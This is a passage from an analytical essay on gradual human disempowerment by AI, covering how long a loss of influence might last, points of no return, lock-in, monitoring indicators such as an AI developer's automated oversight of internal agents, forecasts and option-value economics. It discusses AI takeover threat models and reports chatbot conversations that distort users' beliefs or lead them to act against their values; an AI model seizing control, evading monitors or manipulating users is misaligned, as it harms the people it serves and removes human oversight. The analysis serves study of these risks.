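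A country that restored human control would then give up some economic growth every year. If its economy grew at 5% a year while its AI-run rivals grew at 10%, after fifty years the rivals would be about ten times larger relative to it than at the start. They could outbid it for energy and materials, and perhaps defeat it in a war. So even if every country preferred a world in which people had more influence, none would want to be the first to restore human control.

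This seems to me the stronger answer, because it relies on the same pressure that causes the loss. But a country with a tenth of its rivals' wealth could still keep its own institutions if it was easy to defend. The defence-dominance that MacAskill expects to preserve existing power could therefore also protect places where people still had influence. The answer also fails if countries agree to limit competition and can check that everyone complies.

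The two answers cover different futures, because entrenchment requires one group, or a stable set of groups, to stop others from replacing it, while the competitive trap requires rivalry to continue. Together they suggest that people would remain without influence whether or not competition ended. But competition could end through an agreement that restored human control. People would have to reach that agreement with whoever held power at the time. Jedlička's objection that conflict can reverse a gradual process therefore matters most in the early years, when people would still have something to bargain with.

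### Objections from Hanson and Karnofsky

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill mixed up two processes in his earlier writing on this subject. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation from them. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable environment gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common.

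Hanson doubts the takeover version. Immortality doesn't give anyone stable values, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly, and old software tends to stop working properly. It doesn't bring dominance either, since a world could contain many competing immortals. He thinks the only nearly plausible takeover scenario is one in which a single AI improves so quickly that it overtakes all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. Even a successful takeover would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

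Some of Hanson's objections have a good reply. An institution run by AI might be able to bring back its founders in their original state and ask whether it has strayed from their plans, which a nation can't do. *AGI and Lock-in* appeared the year after Hanson's review and explains in much more detail how values could remain stable. It doesn't show that anyone will achieve the necessary dominance, though, so Hanson's doubts about a takeover still count against the idea that drift must end with an entrenched ruler.

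They count for much less against the competitive trap, which is a version of the second process Hanson describes. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run. If the fittest institutions were those that didn't consult people, human influence could disappear without a takeover, and his objection would be little comfort.

Hanson's criticism also applies to the most obvious remedy, a world authority strong enough to limit competition. Such an authority might also be strong enough to freeze its own values, and Hanson expects central powers like this to cause convergence much faster than competition would. People trying to escape competition could therefore create the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

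Karnofsky worries that competition might prevent anything from lasting. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor everything. But it is less likely to stop societies from attacking or threatening one another, and a government in full control at home could still lose a war.

He gives some reasons why this rivalry might end. A head start of only a few months in developing advanced AI might give one country the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology. The major powers might instead divide up space by treaty, or find settlements too hard to attack. If rivalry continued, it could lead to what he calls "true dynamism", a future that remains open and unpredictable.

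But Karnofsky also describes a future in which competition continues and predictably gives most of the galaxy to the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings, who might do little except gather resources. Governments and borders could keep changing in such a world without people ever regaining their influence. Continual change helps people only if it sometimes favours institutions that need them or choose to listen to them. Wars often favoured such institutions in the past because rulers needed soldiers and taxpayers, but a war between automated armies would not create that need.

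### Calculating the expected length

These arguments leave a very wide range of possible answers, and simple arithmetic shows why the range matters. Let r be the chance each year that something overturns the loss and restores people's influence. If r stays constant, the probability that the loss is still in place after t years is e^(−rt), and its expected length is the sum of these probabilities over all future time:

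∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

If r, the annual chance that the loss ends, is 1%, the loss lasts 100 years on average, and if r is one in a million, it lasts a million years. The lower rate matches Ord's estimate of the natural risk to humanity, which is 1 in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. A loss that only a natural catastrophe on that scale could end would therefore last about a million years on average.

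Now suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 1% and a 10% chance that it is one in a million. The expected length is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000,000, or about 100,000 years. All but 90 years of this total comes from the unlikely case. Averaging the two rates first gives roughly 0.9% a year and a mistaken expected length of only 111 years.

The average can also mislead in the other direction, because with these numbers the loss would more likely than not end within 81 years. The table shows what happens if the very stable case is less likely.

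| Chance that r is one in a million | Expected length | Even chance of ending within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 years | 81 years |
| 1% | about 10,000 years | 70 years |
| 0.1% | about 1,100 years | 69 years |

Someone could therefore accept most of what the sceptics say about how a loss of influence would typically go and still expect it to last thousands of years on average. To avoid this conclusion, they would have to be extremely confident that the very stable case won't happen. The 10% probability used here for that case is only an illustration, but Hanson's and Karnofsky's arguments seem too uncertain to justify a probability below 1%.

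The estimate would also change as time passed without a recovery. After 500 years, the chance that the loss was the very stable kind would have risen from 10% to about 94%, because a loss with a 1% chance of ending each year would probably have ended by then. That evidence would come far too late to help anyone decide whether to prevent the loss.

### What Tarsney's work adds

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), uses the same mathematics to ask whether trying to improve the far future can do more good than helping people now. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which he assumes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. Spending on extinction risk has only a tiny chance of making a difference, but the difference could last a very long time.

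The effect of preventing extinction lasts until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event", after which the original success no longer matters. If people prevent extinction today, a later catastrophe could still destroy civilisation. If they fail, another intelligent species might eventually build a new one. Tarsney's r is the combined rate of both kinds of event.

For human influence, this means the loss can last much longer than the benefit of preventing it. Suppose people who lost their influence had a one in a million chance each year of regaining it, so that the loss would last a million years on average. If people who kept their influence still had a 0.1% chance each year of losing it later, prevention would make a difference for only about 1,000 years on average. An early measure that delays disempowerment by a few decades is therefore worth much less than one that also makes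 people's influence hard to take away later.

Tarsney's comparison is very sensitive to r. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, and if civilisation never leaves Earth, reducing extinction risk does more good than public health only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. If civilisation spreads through space, r can be as high as 1.35 in 10,000 a year, because the amount at stake keeps growing. More generous assumptions about how much good the money could do and how much value Earth could support raise the limit for an Earth-bound civilisation to about 0.6% a year. These figures are for extinction and don't carry over to human influence, but a similar calculation for influence would probably be just as sensitive to r.

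When Tarsney accounts for uncertainty about r, most of the expected value comes from the unlikely stable cases, as in the simpler calculation above. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation spreads through space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no higher than one in a million. The chance of both is only one in a million, but that possibility alone makes reducing extinction risk about 47 times as valuable as the public health programme.

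Tarsney is uneasy about this. Many people doubt that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes should decide what we do, a worry that philosophers call "fanaticism", and there is no agreed way to limit their influence. A 10% or even 1% chance of a very stable loss isn't tiny in this sense. But the chance that one law or research grant would prevent such a loss could be tiny, so the worry may still apply when people choose between specific measures.

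He also suggests that changes to institutions and values may be easier to undo than extinction, or easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails. If so, r would be higher for human influence than for survival, and losing that influence would deserve less weight than a simple comparison with extinction implies. History makes this a fair presumption, but the case for AGI-run institutions is essentially that it could stop holding. Nobody has a record of forecasts over centuries that could settle the matter. Tarsney notes that even expert political forecasts fell towards chance accuracy within about five years.

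How much this uncertainty matters depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. In the example with a 10% chance of a very stable loss, the expected time without influence over the next 200 years is about 98 years, and only 20 of those come from the stable case. A government concerned with its citizens' grandchildren would therefore have most of its reason to act even if it ignored the remote future. The start date of the loss would matter more to that government than whether the loss lasted ten thousand years or a million.

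## Estimating how much time is left

People who want to prevent a permanent loss of influence have to act before the point of no return, which could come years before most of them notice that anything is wrong. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies this argument to reducing the danger from AI. He thinks people should plan around the date after which they can no longer do much to change the outcome, rather than the date they usually try to predict, when AI systems will be firmly in charge, giving orders and controlling the use of force.

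In one of his examples, a company has built a superhuman AI system but not released it. Nobody knows how to give it the right goals, rivals will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. By that point it is too late, even if the machines take years to gain control.

His other examples are closer to gradual disempowerment. Fairly weak AI systems might spread through the economy and make so much money that any attempt to slow AI development would meet overwhelming political opposition. Or AI systems that were good at persuasion and little else might divide people so much that no government took the danger seriously. In either case, most people could still have jobs, votes and rising incomes.

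These examples show that an early point of no return is possible, but not that it is likely. Political opposition can fade, as it did when governments eventually restricted tobacco. If nobody can pass a law on AI for some years, that setback might be temporary, unless people lose the means to enforce such a law before the politics changes.

Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose their influence over several years, and that this might already have begun. A single date is then a simplification, because the chance of success falls with each year of delay instead of vanishing on a particular day. Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of working if people start it now, 50% if they start in three years and 20% if they start in ten.

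Different measures would also stop working at different times. Strikes might stop working long before courts do. Strictly, the point of no return comes when the last useful measure fails, but a union that relies on strikes needs to know when strikes will fail.

### Why economic growth could be a late warning

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before AI makes the world economy grow much faster, so waiting for that growth could mean acting too late. Better AI could cause both, but each might require different abilities, and those abilities might take different amounts of time to have an effect.

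One reason to expect this is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI would probably have to be cheaper than people in a huge number of jobs, and companies would have to design new products and build factories. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single system that was a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case growth could stay normal while AI became far more capable.

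Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700, people outside Europe could do much less to change the outcome than they could have in 1000 or 1500.

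He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and later history gives another reason for caution. Most of the colonies eventually became independent, so many of their people regained a good deal of influence, although many Indigenous peoples in the Americas did not. A loss of influence can be practically impossible to prevent by a certain date and still be reversible centuries later.

The essay says only that there is a good chance the point of no return will come before growth speeds up, and that it could also come years after. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo goes slightly further and says it will probably come before. His argument works best for a seizure of power, which many of his scenarios involve. Gradual disempowerment happens largely because AI replaces workers, so economic statistics should show more signs of it. Total output would still be a poor guide, because it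 could grow quickly or slowly while people's part in producing it shrank.

### How a temporary hold on power could become permanent

The point of no return could also come before anyone has the technology to hold power permanently. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will stay for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

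Whether they can keep power forever depends on how quickly the danger of losing it shrinks. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in each later period. The probability that they never lose it is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

If their chance of losing power stays at 10% per period, the probability that they keep it for n periods is 0.9ⁿ. This is 35% for ten periods and about 0.5% for fifty, so they will almost surely lose power in the end.

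The danger also has to shrink fast enough. If the chance of losing power in each period is 10% divided by the period's number (10% in the first, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on), the leaders will eventually lose power, though they have a 47% chance of lasting a thousand periods. They can keep power permanently only if the chances over all future periods add up to a finite total. If the chance starts at 10% and halves each period, for example, the total is 20%.

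The length of the periods also matters. If each one lasts twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, the first six cover 630 years. Leaders with a 10% chance of losing power in each period would have a 53% chance of lasting that long, and the difference between this and permanent rule would matter little to most people living under them.

The same arithmetic applies even without a ruler. Suppose people have lost their influence and have a 5% chance each year of regaining it, but this chance halves every decade as institutions adapt to running without them. They would have about a 40% chance of succeeding in the first decade, but only a 64% chance of ever succeeding. Most of that chance would come in the early years, when the loss might still look temporary.

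MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, and that tyrants aren't the only ones who could do it. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in some form for about 250 years. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions around those values, the values could last far longer. People who want to protect human influence could similarly use the influence they have now to make human influence harder to take away.

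His evidence that rulers would try to entrench themselves is that they have tried throughout history. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in the thirteenth century to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and Stalin murdered around a million people in the Great Terror. This is convincing evidence that rulers want to entrench themselves, but weaker evidence that they can succeed. Stalin's successors started to undo parts of his system soon after he died in 1953. The argument therefore depends on AI making each period safer for rulers than the last, which past technology rarely did for long.

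### Working out the latest time to start

Once someone has estimated the point of no return, they can work backwards:

latest start = point of no return − lead time

Lead time is how long a measure takes to have an effect after people decide to pursue it. It can be several years. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with many of its rules due to apply only later. A constitutional amendment or an international treaty could easily take longer.

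Because nobody knows when the point of no return will come, the calculation has to use a range. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any time between 4 and 14 years from now, and a measure has a lead time of 6 years. If people start now, the measure takes effect in year 6, and the chance that the point of no return has already passed is (6 − 4)/10, or 20%. If they wait two years for clearer evidence, the measure takes effect in year 8 and the chance rises to 40%. Each additional year of waiting adds 10 percentage points, so a measure started in year 8 is certain to be too late.

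Planning around the average point of no return would be a mistake. In this example the average is year 9, so someone who subtracted the 6 years of lead time would start in year 3 and be too late half the time.

A shorter lead time helps as much as an earlier start. If people could cut it from six years to four, perhaps by drafting the law in advance, they could wait two years and still have only a 20% chance of being too late. But if the clearer evidence took a third year to collect and publish, the chance of being too late with the original six-year lead time would be 50%.

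The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out what people might learn by waiting and the harm a premature measure might do. It is useful for showing which estimates matter. For a measure with a six-year lead time, evidence that the point of no return was at least 10 years away would show that a two-year delay was safe, while evidence that it was 30 rather than 40 years away would make no difference.

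### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the systems in which people could lose influence.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; how much AI spends without supervision; how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people |
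| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in the way culture spreads; AI's ability to move people, write persuasively and create ideologies |
| State | The complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them; AI's role in legal work, policymaking and security forces; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

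Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's part in activities such as lobbying, which turn power in one system into power in another. Few of these indicators seem to be covered by regular statistics, so most of the available readings are only loosely related to what they want to know.

Labour's share of GDP has by far the longest record. It had been around 60% in the US for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, with no sign of a loss of influence. Companies have since adopted much more capable AI, but labour's share could lag behind even a large change, because a company can let AI make its decisions while keeping its staff on the payroll. It could also hold steady while a small group of AI engineers took a growing part of all wages. A fall would be hard to interpret too, since labour's share can drop for reasons unrelated to AI.

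Surveys of firms' AI use, such as the US Census Bureau's, can detect change sooner. But if they record only whether a firm uses AI, a bakery that drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that lets AI decide claims. Data on how people and AI divide the work are more useful.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, classifies a conversation as "augmented" if the person and Claude work on a task together and as "automated" if the person mostly hands the task over. In November 2025, 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai website were augmented, up 5 percentage points, and 45% were automated, down 4. The previous report had found more automated conversations than augmented ones. Anthropic also changed the product during this period, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean people became more reluctant to delegate.

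Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the ten most common tasks made up 32% of use, up from 28%. This suggests much of their use is still concentrated in a few kinds of work, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions. In a separate study of programming with Claude, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. Someone who still chooses the aim may have handed over a lot of work without giving up much influence.

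### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

AI companies are probably a good place to look for early signs, because they have the best systems and the strongest reasons to use them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

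Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude at least collaborated with people and could do large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at AL5.

The speed of this change is more worrying than the level. An indicator that rises by 25 percentage points in six months could change completely before a legislature finished debating a response. But Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, such as staff Slack messages, and it covers one unusual company. The index also measures who does the work, and a person who supervises a task may still be able to stop it or change its purpose.

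Other figures that Mint reports are more informative about supervision. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

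People therefore examined about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. They may still have been in control, depending on whether they could change the monitoring rules and whether the right 50 cases reached them. A government that wanted to track human influence could usefully ask every large AI developer for this sort of figure.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026. Yet the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for instructions, feedback or approval, so staff evidently still played an essential part in the work. The waiting also gives the company a strong reason to rely on staff less. Pistillo and colleagues expect the handover to proceed in this way. The waiting time could fall because people give instructions faster or because the company stops asking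 for their approval, and only the second would mean a loss of influence.

### What conversations with Claude reveal

Some of the best data on culture come from *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, used AI to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values.

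Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. The researchers also found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and that people had acted against their values in 0.018%, including cases where people sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it. The true rates could be higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so.

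Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A company or government that looked only at the overall average could miss a problem in the subjects that matter most for how people vote and live.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who gave ratings could explain it. Users also rated these conversations positively more often than average, so companies that train their systems to please users may have little commercial reason to fix the problem.

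The study is best read as an early sign of whether people's choices will still be their own when they have influence. It doesn't measure their influence over institutions, which they could lose even if every chatbot gave good advice.

Heavy use of AI can even increase people's influence. A tenants' group that could never afford a lawyer might use AI to challenge an unfair eviction policy and win. To tell heavy use from lost influence, researchers would have to find out whether outcomes change when people want something different. On Kulveit and colleagues' list, the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring this. Researchers could compare how much policy changes after a new party wins an election with how much it changed in earlier decades, or check how often officials overrule an AI recommendation and whether their decisions stand.

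### What forecasts add

Since the indicators cannot give a date, people often use forecasts of AGI instead, which cover a very wide range. In August 2025, MacAskill's Forethought essay quoted forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. That leaves a 23% chance that AGI is at least two decades away and a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

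Automated AI research could come sooner. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, says that if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill sees a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, will start within ten years. If the point of no return comes by the time this starts, a reform that takes ten years would have at least a one in three chance of coming too late, even if people started immediately. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and people might instead keep control through such a period.

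Only one forecast here is specifically about a gradual loss. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to its extinction. He puts most of this probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Control would then be lost about ten years before the end, so anyone who waited for people to start dying would act far too late. Critch's estimate is one researcher's judgement, though, and much more pessimistic than a forecast of AGI alone would justify.

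AGI forecasts also leave out the time companies and governments would need to put AGI to use. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs and the time when AI does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than 3 years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than 10. By that estimate, if such AI arrived in 2035, it would have an even chance of doing half of knowledge jobs by 2045. A long gap would give people more time to respond, unless they had already lost the political means to do so.

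The point of no return could therefore come before or after AGI. MacAskill's argument allows for it to come before AGI exists, perhaps quite soon, while slow adoption or strong institutions could delay it until decades afterwards.

The most recent evidence suggests giving more weight to the early part of the range. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR, in an assessment published in November 2026, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of uncertainty, was 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development.

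A speed-up shortens the time before the point of no return but does little to make passing a law faster. In the earlier example, the point of no return was equally likely to come at any time from year 4 to year 14. If everything leading up to it happened twice as fast, the range would be year 2 to year 7. A measure with a six-year lead time would then have an 80% chance of being too late, up from 20%, even if people started now. With a speed-up of 1.3, the chance would be 38%, and with a speed-up of 3, the measure would certainly be too late.

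This calculation assumes that the speed of AI development determines how quickly people lose influence. If persuading hospitals, courts and ministries to rely on AI is the slower step, faster research would matter much less. The estimate is also uncertain because, according to Diario Popular, METR's measure uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

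### Why no indicator has a known critical value

Nobody knows whether people could still regain their influence if, for example, labour's share of GDP fell below 30%. Doctors know which blood pressures are dangerous because they have seen what happened to many patients, but no society has yet replaced most of its workers with AI, so there are no cases to learn from. Some models produce thresholds, but these depend on numbers that researchers have mostly had to assume.

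The critical value of each indicator would also depend on the others. A country where labour's share had fallen to 40% might be fairly safe if most households owned stock in AI companies and soldiers could still refuse orders. Another country might be in serious danger at 55% if it had an automated army and no independent courts. No single worldwide threshold for labour's share would be right for both.

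For some indicators, it isn't clear which direction is dangerous. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows signs that AI might be causing explosive economic growth, most of them proposed by the economist William Nordhaus. One is the amount of capital used per unit of output, which the Lab expects to fall eventually, though it describes the direction of the effect as ambiguous. Another is productivity growth that standard economic accounts miss, but regular estimates of this are hard to find. Indicators of human influence are also ambiguous in direction. If ministers asked AI for advice more often, they might be losing control of policy or gaining control of departments that used to ignore them.

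Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers do not yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Until they do, a government that set a numerical threshold for new rules would be judging how much risk to accept. A sensible threshold would be one that AI was likely to reach early, since the response would take time.

Governments could also test directly how much people could take back from AI. A tax office could ask its staff to spend a month each year auditing a sample of companies without using AI, and record how long the work took and how many errors they missed. If the results got worse every year, the office would know that recovery was becoming harder, but not when it would become impossible.

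## Calculating the value of acting now against waiting to learn

A government that can't tell how close it is to the point of no return may want to wait for better evidence. While it waits, it could refuse to give AI more power, or it could let AI take on more power and put off restricting it. If people can't take the power back, only refusing leaves both choices open. Economists call the extra value of keeping later choices open "option value", and they have had ways to calculate it since the 1970s.

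### Why keeping a choice open has value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a natural area. People can build on a preserved forest later, but they can't get the old forest back once they have built on it. Suppose they will know more in ten years about what the forest is worth. They can use that knowledge only if the forest is still there, so preserving it has an extra value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity somewhat.

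Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a motorway around Paris that might destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the extra value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People would gain nothing by keeping the choice open if they already knew the danger, could undo the decision or would never learn more.

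### A worked example

Suppose a government could delegate its whole administration to AI. Delegation would bring benefits worth 20 now and 200 later, in invented units, but there is a 10% chance that it would make people lose their influence permanently, a loss of 1,000. That figure has to cover the whole length of the loss. Delegating now is worth

20 + 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 120

If the government holds back, it gives up the 20. If it then learns nothing, its best choice later is still to delegate, which is worth 200 − 100 = 100. A planner who ignores the possibility of learning would compare 120 with 100 and delegate at once, which is the mistake Henry described.

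Now suppose the government will know by then whether the danger is real. It has a 90% chance of being able to delegate safely and collect 200, and a 10% chance of refusing and collecting nothing, so holding back is worth 180. Learning adds 80 to the value of holding back and nothing to the value of delegating now, because a government that has already delegated can't act on what it learns.

If the chance of learning the truth in time is q, holding back is worth

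180q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 80q

This is more than 120 if q is above 25%. So restraint could be the better choice even if a government thinks that delegation is probably safe and that it will probably learn nothing by waiting.

The same calculation works for other probabilities of danger. Learning about a real danger in time saves the government 800, the loss of 1,000 minus the benefits of 200, and holding back loses it 20. If p is the chance that the danger is real and q is the chance of learning the truth in time, restraint is better when 800pq is greater than 20, which means pq is above 2.5%. (If p is above 20%, the calculation changes, because a government that learned nothing would never delegate.) A government that put the danger at 5% would need more than a 50% chance of learning the truth.

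The benefits lost by waiting matter just as much. If delegating now brought benefits of 70 instead of 20, waiting would be worthwhile only if the government had more than an 87.5% chance of learning. If the benefits exceeded 80, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if the government were certain to learn.

### When people can't undo restraint

So far, the government has been able to lift its restrictions whenever it likes. But policies can also be irreversible. The OECD points out that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, may be impossible to recover, and that a policy's costs can be irreversible in the same way. A ban on AI might also outlast its purpose because the officials who enforce it, or the workers it protects, fight to keep it.

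Let s be the chance that the government can't lift its restraint even when delegation proves safe. With full learning, restraint is worth 180(1 − s), which is more than 120 only if s is below one third. If learning is uncertain too, restraint is worth (1 − s)(100 + 80q), and s must be even lower for that to exceed 120.

| Chance of learning the truth | Value of restraint that people can always lift | Highest acceptable chance of getting stuck |
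|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 0% |
| 50% | 140 | 14% |
| 75% | 160 | 25% |
| 100% | 180 | 33% |

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a moratorium presented as temporary could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Officials could postpone launching an AI system each time the date arrived, just as someone who means to swim but hates cold water can put off getting in indefinitely.

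The risk would depend on the kind of pause. If a leading company slowed down voluntarily, its pause would end when its rivals caught up. A national moratorium could last longer. Bostrom sees the most danger in a tightly enforced worldwide ban, because it would stop AI development everywhere.

Climate economists have studied these two opposing kinds of irreversibility for decades. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before knowing how bad warming will be. But a country that builds expensive low-carbon equipment can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. In *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), Charles Kolstad argued that the lasting effect of emissions changes today's best policy only if people might later want to bring emissions below zero. If they could make up for today's emissions by cutting more later,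 expecting to learn more could be a reason to spend less on cuts now.

Restraint in delegating to AI has option value only if stricter rules later couldn't make up for delegating today. A firm that can rehire its recruiters loses little by trying an AI system first, but later rules may not make up for the loss if a state gives up its human army.

### Telling which way learning pushes

Larry Epstein gave a more general test in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let x be the share of work the government delegates now, let π be its later estimate of the danger, and let J(x, π) be the best result it can then achieve. The test depends on ∂J/∂x, the effect of a little more delegation now on that later result. Better information favours delegating less now if ∂J/∂x is a concave function of π, meaning its graph bends downwards, and delegating more now if it is convex.

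In the worked example, where delegation is permanent,

∂J/∂x = min(0, 200 − 1,000π)

The later effect of delegating now is zero if π is below 20%, because the government would delegate everything later anyway. Above 20% it is negative, because the government would regret whatever it had already delegated. The function is concave, so learning favours caution. Without learning, π stays at 10% and the later effect is zero, so the immediate gain of 20 makes delegating now worthwhile. With full learning, the later effect averages −80, which outweighs that gain.

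If the government could always withdraw delegation but could never expand it, the formula would be max(0, 200 − 1,000π). This is convex, so the prospect of learning would be a reason to delegate more now.

Many real problems fit neither case. Alistair and David Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that a standard climate problem doesn't meet Epstein's condition, so the prospect of learning could justify either higher or lower emissions today. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect, which favours caution, holds more widely than economists generally recognise, including whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The worked example meets that condition, because information is worth 80 to a government that has held back and nothing to one that has delegated. But the effect fails if people are very unwilling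 to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Economists have built models of this kind for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology might cause a disaster, after which some industries could not switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

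In their model, an industry should switch when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and α is how well the new technology suits the industry. A disaster is coming with probability μ, and λ is how quickly it would arrive. The chance that the industry would then be stuck is η, and δ sets the size of the damage. People discount the future at rate ρ.

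Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of coming and would arrive at a rate of 5% a year, and half of the industries using the technology would then be stuck. Let α be 1, δ be 2, the discount rate be 5% and the old technology's growth rate be 1%. If the new technology grows at 3% a year, an industry should wait to adopt it until it is 1.5 times as good as the old one. At 4% growth, the industry should wait until it is 2.25 times as good.

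Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a more promising technology more cautiously. First, they assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Second, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. As the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best rate of adoption falls almost to zero.

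Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt a new technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the harm it might cause. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-made disinformation that did enormous damage to democracy. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. If that isn't practical, they suggest that governments could ban the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough. For human influence, this would presumably mean automating armies, police and courts last.

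### How people learn about the danger

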